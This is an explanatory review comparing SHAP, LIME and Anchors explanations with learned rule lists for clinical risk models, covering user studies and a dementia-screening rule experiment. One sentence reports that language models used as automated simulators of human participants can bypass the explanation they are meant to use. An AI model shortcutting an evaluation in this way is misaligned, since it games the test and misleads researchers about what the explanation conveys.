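# Feature-importance and rule-based explanations for clinicians: which they prefer, and what wins their trust

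## How a ranked list and a rule explain the same prediction

Feature-importance and rule-based explanations are two ways of showing a doctor or nurse why a computer model made a particular prediction about a patient. A feature-importance explanation is a list or chart that scores how much each of the patient's measurements raised or lowered the prediction. A rule-based explanation is one or more if-then statements giving conditions under which the model makes that prediction. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence hope that such explanations will help clinicians follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether either form does this and which one clinicians prefer.

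The models discussed here are clinical risk models, which take data that a hospital already holds, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and return the probability of an event such as death, readmission or a malignant tumour. Some are short enough to read. A points score that adds two for old age and three for kidney disease needs no further explanation, because anyone can redo the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call a simple model its own best explanation. But when a model consists of several hundred decision trees, or is a neural network with thousands of weights, its developers can print every number in it and still be unable to say why one patient's risk came out at 90%.

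Developers accept this because complex models often predict better. Duell (2021), in *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, trained several models on synthetic English cancer records and compared how often they correctly classed patients as dead or alive. For lung cancer, XGBoost, a program that builds large collections of decision trees, was right for 78% of patients. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that medical statisticians have long used and can read, was right for 68%. For all cancers together the figures were 76% and 75%, so a hospital would lose little accuracy by choosing logistic regression. Where the gap is wide, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of one prediction that a separate method produces by examining the finished model from outside.

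### Scores that add up to the prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the post-hoc method that clinicians see most often in studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 studies in which people judged explanations of a working health model. Feature-importance explanations appeared in 58 of them and rule-based ones in 10. SHAP appeared in 17, more than any other single method.

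Lundberg and Lee took the formula for SHAP from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP the players are the patient's measurements. The winnings are the distance between the model's prediction for this patient and a reference value, the average prediction for a patient about whom the model has no information. The score of measurement *i* is

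$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of measurements, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's average prediction given only the measurements in *S*. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the measurements could be added.

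This example uses an invented patient with heart failure and made-up numbers. The model predicts the risk of death within a year, and its reference value is 0.20. Two of the patient's blood results are abnormally high: NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work poorly. The model predicts 0.60 given the high NT-proBNP alone, 0.30 given the high creatinine alone, and 0.90 given both. The patient's other results don't change the prediction.

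The contribution of NT-proBNP depends on the order in which the features are added. If it is added first, it raises the predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. If it is added after creatinine, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.90, an increase of 0.60. Shapley's formula averages the two increases, giving NT-proBNP a contribution of 0.50.

| Order of arrival | NT-proBNP adds | Creatinine adds |
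|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP first | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Creatinine first | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The scores sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.20 and 0.90. A clinician would see a short bar chart with NT-proBNP (+0.50) above creatinine (+0.20).

Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They showed that Shapley's formula is the only way to assign additive scores that satisfies local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a missing input gets a score of zero. The second is that an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other ways of scoring inputs, but it does not imply that a clinician will find the scores useful or that lowering the patient's creatinine would lower the patient's risk.

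The full formula for the scores needs a prediction for every possible group of measurements, and 19 blood tests already make 524,288 groups. Programs therefore sample the groups or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation. For tree-based models, the calculation can be exact. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, ran SHAP on a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) for four public healthcare datasets, and the scores reproduced the forest's output exactly. Many programs also take a shortcut with the measurements left out of a group. To work out the prediction from NT-proBNP alone, for example, they fill in creatinine values from other patients as though the two results were unrelated. When two tests rise and fall together, some of the resulting combinations describe patients who do not exist, and the scores depend partly on the model's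 predictions for them.

### A rule that is enough for the prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, present a method that looks for a few facts about the patient that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the other measurements are, rather than dividing up the prediction. Citing earlier studies, they wrote that users prefer rules to the alternatives and trust and understand them better, and they also ran their own test with students.

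Anchors explains a category, so the invented heart-failure model needs a cut-off. Suppose it labels every patient at 0.50 or above as high risk. The patient at 0.90 gets that label. A rule *A* is an anchor for this patient, *x*, if the patient satisfies it and

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr] \geq \tau$$

Here *z* is an altered case, a variant of the patient that still meets the rule's conditions but may differ in everything else. For tables of patient data, the program makes altered cases by keeping the measurements in the rule fixed and copying the rest of the row from another patient. The expression in brackets is 1 when the model makes the same prediction for the altered case as for the patient, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the rule's precision, the share of altered cases for which the prediction stays the same. The threshold τ is usually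 0.95. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and tries each condition that is true of the patient. "NT-proBNP high" has a precision of 0.82 and a coverage of 0.30. The model changes its label in 18% of the altered cases, so the rule fails the 0.95 precision threshold and the program tries adding a second condition. "NT-proBNP high and creatinine high" passes, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The second condition raises precision by 15 points but cuts coverage by more than half.

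To guard against a bad early choice, the algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues keeps ten candidate rules at each step instead of one. Among all the rules that pass the precision threshold, it returns the one with the largest coverage. Calculating precision exactly would mean running the model on every conceivable altered case, so the algorithm estimates it from samples. It uses most of them on the candidates that are hardest to separate, and accepts a rule only when the samples show with 95% confidence that its precision is above the threshold. The explanations in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes each to produce, which matters for anyone planning to use them on a ward.

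Anchors for real clinical models look much like the invented one. Duell computed one for a synthetic lung-cancer patient, a 75-year-old man whom the XGBoost model correctly classed as dead. The anchor had a single condition, "M Best = 1b", a code recording that the cancer had spread beyond the original tumour. Its precision was 0.96, meaning that the model still predicted "dead" in 96% of the altered records that carried the code, and its coverage was 0.22, meaning that the code applied to 22% of records. Duell also explained the same prediction with LIME, an older feature-importance method that fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one patient. The spread of the cancer also ranked first in LIME's list, with a weight of 0.21, followed by the code for the tumour's behaviour with 0.12 and six smaller entries. For this patient, both explanations give the same main reason, but the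 list has seven more entries to read.

### What each form leaves out

A cardiologist cannot tell from a score of +0.50 for NT-proBNP how high a result has to be before the model treats it as high, or how far it would have to fall for the risk to come down. The rule does give a threshold, because a printed anchor has a figure in place of the word "high".

The list also does not show how the two results interact. Separately they add 0.40 and 0.10 to the risk, but together they add 0.70, which is 0.20 more than the sum. SHAP splits this surplus, which comes from the interaction, evenly between the two results. A second model with no interaction could predict 0.70 from the high NT-proBNP alone, 0.40 from the high creatinine alone and 0.90 from both. Its SHAP scores for this patient would also be 0.50 and 0.20. A clinician who sees only the list cannot tell the two models apart, although they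 predict different risks for a patient with high NT-proBNP but without high creatinine.

The anchor has the opposite weaknesses. It presents NT-proBNP and creatinine as equals, without showing that NT-proBNP contributes most to the prediction. It also gives no information about the 88% of cases that lie outside it. The two high results are sufficient for a high-risk label but not necessary, so one high result does not imply low risk, though readers may naturally assume it does. The invented figures imply that the model labels roughly 72% of cases with a high NT-proBNP and a normal creatinine as high risk.

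An anchor can also omit evidence against the prediction. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, Ucuzal and Kıvrak (2025) trained models on blood tests from 309 women with ovarian masses and published both kinds of explanation for one woman's prediction. The anchor for a benign prediction had four conditions: globulin at or below 29.90, the tumour marker AFP at or below 1.63, the enzyme ALP at or below 71.00, and sodium between 140.50 and 142.40. Its precision was 1.0 and its coverage 0.025. In the SHAP explanation, HE4, an established marker of ovarian cancer, pushed the prediction strongly towards malignancy (+2.05), but the low AFP outweighed it (−2.51). These scores are not probabilities, and a reader has to know the scale to interpret them; the model's final output was −1.991. The rule omits HE4, so a gynaecologist who read only the rule would not learn that one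 of the test results counted strongly towards cancer. The rule does include a sodium window 1.9 units wide, well inside the normal range. The paper describes this patient's prediction as malignant in one passage and benign in another, so the case is useful for comparing the form of the two explanations but is poor evidence about diagnosis.

Rules explain a prediction less well the closer it is to the cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model predicts to earn over $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his data would change the prediction, so his anchor needs nine of the twelve facts on file. They concede that a feature-importance explanation may be preferable in such cases. This is a problem for using rules in medicine, because the patients on whom clinicians want a second opinion are often borderline.

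Lowering the threshold can produce shorter rules that apply to more patients. Qureshi and colleagues found that stricter thresholds reduced coverage on their healthcare data. But with a lower threshold, the model may change its prediction in more of the cases that meet the rule. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis of mild–moderate COVID-19 using haematological markers* lists ten anchors in a table, nine of them with a precision below 0.95. The lowest is 0.74, which means that the model changes its prediction in about one of every four altered cases. Two rows have the same conditions, a very low eosinophil count and low ALP, but opposite predictions, with precisions of 0.95 and 0.94. The two precisions cannot both be right for a model that chooses between Covid-19 and no Covid-19, because the two shares cannot add up to more than one, so a precision printed next to a rule is worth checking.

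Some of the studies with clinicians also include counterfactual explanations, which show one way to change the patient's data so that the model would make a different prediction. For example, the model might label the heart-failure patient low risk if NT-proBNP were normal and everything else stayed the same. A counterfactual does not give weights or identify a group of patients for whom the prediction is stable.

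### What makes a rule accurate

A rule's precision measures how often it agrees with the model, which may be wrong, so a precision of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of patients who fit the rule will die. Duell's lung-cancer model misclassified 22% of patients, and Anchors could still produce a rule with a precision above 0.95 to explain each of those mistakes. Published clinical papers misread precision in this way. *Predicting diabetic peripheral neuropathy through advanced plantar pressure analysis* reports a one-condition anchor with a precision of 1.0 and says that such a rule "consistently and flawlessly predicts the desired result", but the precision shows only that the rule always matches the model's output.

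When someone calls a rule accurate, then, they may mean that it agrees with the model. They may mean that it predicts what happens to patients, which takes a comparison with outcomes in patients whom the developers did not use to build it. Or they may mean that it is medically sound: that its conditions make sense as reasons and that a doctor could act on it without doing harm. A rule can have any one of these without the others. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a stark example from outside medicine, a model of re-offending among released prisoners. One of its anchors predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. As an account of the model the rule was accurate, and for that very reason it was good evidence that nobody should use the model for bail decisions. (Agreement with the model is also a different thing from agreement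 with the reasons a clinician would have given.)

Which of these meanings applies depends on the kind of rule, and researchers studying clinicians use the word "rule" for at least three different things. One is an anchor, a rule that explains a single prediction made by a separate model. If a doctor rejects an anchor, the fault may lie in the anchor or in the model, and the doctor usually can't tell which.

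In a whole rule model, the rules are the model itself, and a learning program derives them directly from patients' records. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* describes a recent version for patients leaving intensive care. Each rule defines a subgroup by a few conditions, such as an age of 30 or more, and gives the proportion of those patients who were readmitted. That proportion is an estimate of an outcome, so a clinician can read it as a risk, which would be a mistake with the number beside an anchor. "Coverage" here means the number of patients who satisfy the rule, whereas for an anchor it means a share. Designers of these models face a trade-off, because a narrow subgroup describes its members well but may contain too few of them for a reliable estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues object that whole rule models are often not accurate enough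 and are hardly usable for text and images.

Experts also write rules by hand, in guidelines and in older decision-support software. These rules are based on what specialists already believe or what trials have found, and how well they predict outcomes in a given hospital has to be tested afterwards. A finding that doctors trust rules may therefore reflect their trust in familiar guidelines, and may not apply to anchors for a neural network.

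### Trust that clinicians report and reliance that they show

Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a model in a questionnaire or interview, while reliance is how far their decisions follow it. Suppose a cardiologist puts the heart-failure patient's risk at 0.40, then sees the model's estimate of 0.90 and moves to 0.75. The change of 0.35 is a measure of reliance, regardless of how much trust the cardiologist later reports. If the model was wrong about this patient, the same change is over-reliance. Preference is separate from both, since a clinician may like a bar chart, give the model a middling score for trust and then follow its recommendation.

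Most healthcare evidence on trust comes from what people report. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence, found that 31 of the 82 studies they reviewed covered it (their discussion section gives 30). Twenty of these used closed questions, typically a rating scale, and three used only open ones. In six, interviewees brought up trust without being explicitly asked about it. One study tracked how self-reported trust changed from case to case and whether the model had been right.

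Only two of the 82 studies examine reliance, which the reviewers define narrowly as a clinician's willingness to hand control to the machine. Some studies claimed to measure reliance by recording how far decisions shifted after people saw the prediction or its explanation, but the reviewers classify these measurements as "explanation power", the capacity of an explanation to make someone accept the prediction. Six studies measured such shifts, and four others looked at agreement with the model or at changed views of its output. Even if all of these count as reliance, researchers study behaviour much less than opinion. The reviewers suggest this is partly because most studies test a prototype only once, whereas people come to rely on a system through repeated use, and partly because it is unclear who is responsible when a clinician follows a model's advice and the patient is harmed.

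The studies are also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative ones, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. If rules get the higher trust score in one hospital and ranked lists in another, the difference may come from the explanations, the clinicians or the wording of the questions.

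## Can people predict the model from a rule? Tests with non-clinicians

Asking people to predict a model's output avoids the problem of questionnaire wording, because their answers are either right or wrong. In forward simulation, researchers show people some of a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then ask what it will predict for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they alter a case and ask whether the model's prediction changes. Both tests score whether participants' answers match the model, even when the model is wrong. The experiments that used these tests to compare rules with weighted lists recruited students and members of the public, and their results conflict.

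### Why a rule might help

In *Nothing Else Matters*, a forerunner of the Anchors paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) name three things to measure: how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are right when they think so, and how much effort this takes. A short rule should do well on the last two. A cardiologist who has read "NT-proBNP high and creatinine high" knows what the invented heart-failure model will predict for the next patient with both results, and that the rule does not apply to a patient whose creatinine is normal. A list of scores for the first patient does not show which other patients it applies to, so she has to guess.

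The Anchors paper uses film reviews to show how feature weights can mislead readers about new cases. For a review containing the words "not bad", the feature-importance method LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would expect a more positive prediction than the model makes. The anchor rule required both "not" and "bad", so nobody would apply it to the second review. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, argue on logical grounds that readers can check an if-then rule's conditions and draw the conclusion, whereas they need technical knowledge to turn a chart of weights into a reason for believing the prediction.

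### The students who could answer "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be re-arrested. Each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and later a second. After each of these three stages, the student predicted the model's output for ten new people. Each student saw anchors for one model and LIME explanations for the other. The researchers told students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

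| Explanations seen | Income: attempted | Income: right when attempted | Re-arrest: attempted | Re-arrest: right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

Anchors were also quicker to use. On the income data, students took 13.0 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. In a second task, a model answered questions about two photographs. With an anchor, students were right in 93.0% of the cases they attempted for one photograph and 98.9% for the other, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

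Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give people a more precise understanding of the model with less effort. For the cases that students chose to answer, the table supports the claim about precision in two of its four comparisons. In the other two, after two explanations on the income data and after one on the re-arrest data, students with LIME attempted more cases and were right slightly more often. If skipped cases are included, students with LIME correctly predicted a larger share of cases in every comparison, including both photographs. On the income data, multiplying the two columns shows that students correctly predicted about 61% of all cases after one LIME explanation and 43% after one anchor, which is no better than the 44% they managed without any explanation. But students with one LIME explanation also made confident wrong predictions in about 28% of the income cases, while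 students with one anchor were more cautious and made none. Whether avoiding those mistakes matters more than the extra correct answers depends on how much harm a confident mistake does.

### The students who had to answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the option to skip. They trained 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 responses across five explanation methods. The data were short film reviews and the income records Ribeiro and colleagues had used.

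In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, put them away, and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and its prediction and had to predict the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, which meant that a student who ignored the model and worked out the true answer would do no better than chance.

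Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the income model's output 70.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6, so their true effect could be zero. Neither method made a detectable difference on the film reviews. The experiment is fair evidence that LIME helps people predict a model of tabular data, but weak evidence that it beats Anchors, because the gap of about six points is smaller than either margin of error.

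The two studies are compatible because students could skip cases in one and had to answer in the other. When a rule didn't apply, students who could skip the case lost nothing, while those who had to answer got no help from the rule. Such cases are common. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors mechanically to new income records, an average anchor for a neural network covered only 7.6% of them. LIME doesn't state which cases its weights apply to, so a student can use them on any case, sometimes wrongly. Memory may also have mattered, since some of Hase and Bansal's students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from 16 explained cases. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that both methods might have done better with examples chosen to cover more of the data.

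A rule can also fail to apply to an altered case. For one film review, the anchor for the positive prediction was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced it with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied, and a student could not tell from it that the prediction would turn negative. To answer correctly, the student needed to know which words were necessary for the prediction, but an anchor gives only a sufficient condition.

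Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. On the income data, LIME averaged 5.4 and Anchors 5.0. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. A rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a larger mismatch between ratings and accuracy. Participants tried to predict the output of a program that judges whether a computer wrote a given text. SHAP and Anchors produced small gains that could have been chance. Participants rated LIME the most useful of the three, although it made them 13% worse at predicting the output.

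Several research groups have tried to replace the human participants with programs, which are cheaper. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to do the forward task and found the same order, with LIME ahead of Anchors and Anchors ahead of no explanation. However, the program received the explanation for the same case it had to predict, and LIME's weights can reveal the answer. Researchers have since turned to language models instead, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. A good score from either kind of program is therefore weak evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanation.

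### Rules in a diabetes task

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to medicine. Dutch adults imagined they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual, with advice from a computer. The advice came from a few rules the researchers had written. One group saw rule-based explanations, which gave the threshold behind the advice and the threshold at which it would have been different (for example, an outdoor temperature below 10 degrees versus one above 30). A second group saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had. A third group saw no explanation.

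The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and picked out the factor that decided it. The rule group identified the deciding factor more often than either of the other groups but was no better at predicting the advice. People who had seen rules also rated their own understanding higher than people who had seen no explanation, but the ratings had no detectable relation to how well participants did. The task may have been too easy to show more, because participants without explanations already found the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

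The second experiment, with 45 other people, measured persuasion and the quality of decisions. The advice was now right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during practice. People given either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none, but neither kind significantly improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. The evidence that rules do this is weak. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one participant who had followed the advice a third of the time, and this exclusion changed the outcome of the analysis. The effect of examples was much clearer (p < 0.001).

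Several participants said afterwards that the explanations were useful but lacked a causal reason. They could see that the advice changed with the temperature, but not why temperature should matter to insulin.

### A larger test in 2026

These experiments had a few dozen participants each. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people online and found that the better form depends on the data. Participants predicted the output of one of two small neural networks, which used six measurements to grade wines or to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some saw a table of weights, some saw a decision tree of if-then rules, and others were switched between the two at random. Each table or tree approximated the whole model, so the study compared the two general forms, not Anchors with SHAP or LIME.

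When the explanation was on the screen, people given rules correctly predicted the model's output on the mushroom data 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people given weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons: the mushroom tree was slightly smaller, and the effects of the measurements in that dataset were less linear. The second reason fits the weakness described earlier, that a ranked list cannot show how two measurements act together.

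In half of the trials, the researchers hid the explanation and participants had to work from memory. Accuracy with rules then fell to 63.9% on both datasets. People with weights did about as well from memory as when they could see the table, and on the wine data they beat the rule group in the hidden trials, by 72.3% to 63.9%. Interviews with 24 students in an earlier stage of the project suggest that trees are harder to use from memory because a person has to recall each measurement and its threshold in the right order. Some students remembered the wrong number. It seems easier to remember that alcohol matters a lot and whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

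Participants also had to change one measurement so that the model's prediction would flip. On the wine data they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, and on the mushroom data the success rates did not differ significantly. This goes against the expectation that rules, because they contain thresholds, better show what would have to change. The tree's thresholds only approximated the model's, so a participant who moved a measurement just past one often hadn't moved it past the model's.

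The mushroom finding supports Ribeiro and colleagues and the wine finding supports Hase and Bansal, so the newer test gives no reason to expect one form of explanation to do better in general. Its participants also had to pass a short comprehension check, which another 300 volunteers, nearly half of those who took it, failed, and a hospital cannot exclude its staff in this way.

### Why clinicians may differ

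Experiments with lay participants are designed to keep prior knowledge out. Van der Waa and colleagues sought people who had no diabetes and knew little about it, and in their interviews Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced the labels "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". A cardiologist, however, has firm views about creatinine before she sees any explanation. She may mispredict the model because she assumes it reasons as she does, or reject a rule that predicts the model perfectly because the rule makes no medical sense. Neither reaction can appear in a test whose participants have no opinion on the subject.

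A clinician's task is also different, because she already sees the model's prediction and has to decide whether it is right for her patient. Being able to predict the model would help if it showed her where the model goes wrong, but the lay tests don't measure that. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as only one component of understanding. Its participants predicted a simple classifier from highlighted graphs, and making the highlighting more correct did not always improve predictions. The option to skip cases also has no full equivalent on a ward, since a doctor can set aside a rule that doesn't apply but still has to treat the patient. Some test conditions do carry over. Clinicians normally have the explanation in front of them, and rules did best under that condition in the 2026 test of rules, although hospital models often use far more than six measurements.

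Being able to predict a model doesn't mean trusting it, either. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors. It reports that when the model was biased, better comprehension went with lower trust, which is a reasonable response to bias.

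## Dementia-screening rules that were accurate and that experts would not use

Doctors were already objecting to accurate rules on medical grounds in the 1990s. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, showed two neurologists short lists of dementia-screening rules that a computer program had learned from patients' records. Rules learned this way classified about 90% of new patients correctly, far more than the usual screening test did. The neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow the rules on a scale from 0 to 10. One gave an average of 3.25 and the other 0.25.

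These lists were whole rule models, so the neurologists were judging the model directly, with no separate explanation in between.

### A rule that rewards wrong answers

The records came from the US Consortium to Establish a Registry for Alzheimer's Disease (CERAD). The task was to separate people with normal memory from people with mild impairment. Most people with dementia did not see a doctor about memory loss until four years after symptoms began, and community doctors often missed the early signs. A simple and reliable screening method could therefore have led to earlier treatment.

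The registry held each patient's age, sex, education and answers to two short questionnaires. Patients gave the date, named a nearby street, recited the months backwards and memorised a name and address. The examiner counted how many times the address had to be repeated before the patient could say it, and how many mistakes the patient made recalling it some minutes later. Doctors normally added up the errors and treated a total above a cut-off as a sign of dementia.

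That cut-off worked badly for mild cases. Pazzani reports in the talk slides *Comprehensible Data Mining* that a limit of nine mistakes correctly identified 99.3% of the normal patients but only 13.7% of the impaired ones, for an overall accuracy of 49.0%. Those figures imply that about 59% of the patients were impaired, so calling every patient impaired would have been more accurate. Pazzani puts general practitioners' accuracy at about 60% and neurologists' at about 85%.

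FOCL, a rule-learning program that Pazzani had helped to develop, averaged 90.6% over 50 random divisions of the data, each with 210 patients for learning and 105 others for testing. Pazzani and colleagues also tried logistic regression and neural networks, which beat the cut-off too, but favoured rules because a practitioner can follow them easily. American managed-care organisations were already using similar guidelines to decide which patients should see a specialist.

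One list that FOCL learned from 300 patients works like this:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and cannot name a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than two repetitions to learn the address and is older than 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than two mistakes recalling the address, the patient is normal.
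4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

Four of the seven conditions contradict medical expectations. Not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing many repetitions and being very old all count towards "normal". A 70-year-old with eight years of schooling who answers every question correctly matches none of the first three rules, so the list classes this patient as impaired. If the same patient forgot the date and the name of the street, the first rule would apply and the result would be normal.

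### How the program came to choose such conditions

FOCL builds a rule one condition at a time. To describe normal patients, it tries every available condition and keeps the one that best separates them from impaired patients. It then looks for a second condition to add, using only the patients who satisfy the first, and goes on until the rule excludes all or nearly all of the impaired patients. Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy, because it takes the best-looking step each time without looking ahead. Pazzani's slides give the score it uses to compare conditions:

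$$\text{gain} = p_1\left[\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_1+n_1} - \log_2\frac{p_0}{p_0+n_0}\right]$$

Here *p*₀ and *n*₀ are the numbers of normal and impaired patients who satisfy the rule so far, and *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the numbers who still satisfy it with the new condition added. A condition scores well if it keeps many normal patients and raises their share of the group.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 12 normal and 4 impaired patients satisfy the rule so far. All four impaired patients get the date right, perhaps one of them by a lucky guess, while five of the normal patients get it wrong. The condition "does not know the date" then keeps five normal patients and no impaired ones, and scores 2.08. "Can name a nearby street" keeps eight normal patients and one impaired one, and scores 1.96, so the program chooses the date condition. If just one of the four impaired patients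 had got the date wrong, the date condition would have scored 0.76 and the program would have chosen the street condition.

Pazzani and colleagues give two causes, and both are present in the example. Late in the search few patients are left, so a wrong diagnosis, a badly scored answer or a lucky guess can make a useless condition look informative. Several conditions are also often about equally informative, and the program has to pick one without any medical knowledge to break the tie.

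Shortening the rules helps only partly. Before trimming, FOCL's lists contained an average of 18.63 conditions, of which 12.13 contradicted expectations. Trimming, which discards whole rules and cuts conditions from the ends of others, reduced the average to 4.65 conditions and raised accuracy from 86.0% to 90.6%. But 2.13 of the remaining conditions, nearly half, still contradicted expectations. Pazzani and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an exhaustive computer search found more than 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 training cases. About 20 of those trees had five or fewer tests, so someone who insisted on a short tree would still have needed another reason to choose one.

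### Letting each answer count in one direction only

Pazzani and colleagues chose agreement with what doctors already know as their criterion. A monotonicity constraint allows a given input to push a learned model's prediction in only one direction. If *f* is the predicted risk of impairment and the constrained input is the number of mistakes, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever patients *x* and *x*′ differ only in that *x*′ made more mistakes.

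This takes a small change to FOCL. A person specifies which way each input should count, and the program removes any condition that runs the other way before it scores the rest. A rule for normal patients can then test whether someone made fewer than a certain number of mistakes, but not whether they made more. For the dementia data, wrong answers and greater age could count only towards impairment, and more education only against it.

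The constraint did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.7% with it and 90.6% without. It shortened the lists only slightly, from an average of 4.65 conditions to 4.30, and by design none of those conditions ran against expectation. Pazzani and colleagues then reversed every constraint, so that, for example, greater age could count only as evidence against dementia. Accuracy fell to 88.1%, a statistically significant drop, but a small one given that every constraint was backwards. They report this in a footnote and don't explain it. The small drop suggests that accuracy was a poor way to detect medically nonsensical rules in these data.

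Pazzani and colleagues accept that a surprising condition could be a discovery, and they would have tolerated such conditions if accuracy had depended on them. But their program could not add a forbidden condition however strong the evidence for it, and they planned a less strict version. A constraint also cannot distinguish a sampling accident from a real pattern with a hidden cause, such as the low death rate that one program found among pneumonia patients with asthma.

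Rules that meet the constraints may still be medically poor. The published example of a constrained list classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal and anyone with five years or fewer as impaired, whatever their answers. Both effects run in the permitted direction, but a neurologist would be unlikely to class a retired professor who could not give the date as normal.

### What the neurologists were willing to follow

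Pazzani and colleagues drew 16 random sets of 200 patients and used FOCL to learn two lists from each set, one with constraints and one without. They printed the 32 lists on separate sheets and gave them to each neurologist in random order. The neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow each list when screening for cognitively impaired patients.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
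|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in the 50 trials | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list in the 50 trials | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions against expectation | 2.13 | 0 |
| Neurologist 1, willingness (0–10) | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2, willingness (0–10) | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each neurologist). The first neurologist had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, which could have influenced the ratings. The second had no connection with the project and did not know its goals, but raised the rating by almost as much (2.13 points, compared with 2.31 for the first).

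The number of conditions that went against expectation also predicted the ratings better than the length of the list did. The correlation between these violations and willingness was 0.433 for the first neurologist and 0.623 for the second, while the correlations for the total number of conditions were 0.208 and 0.020. (The paper prints all of these without a minus sign, although more violations went with less willingness.) At the time, most researchers who wanted comprehensible rules tried to make them shorter. These two neurologists cared more about what the conditions were. However, all the lists were short, and a list of 40 conditions might have put them off for its length alone.

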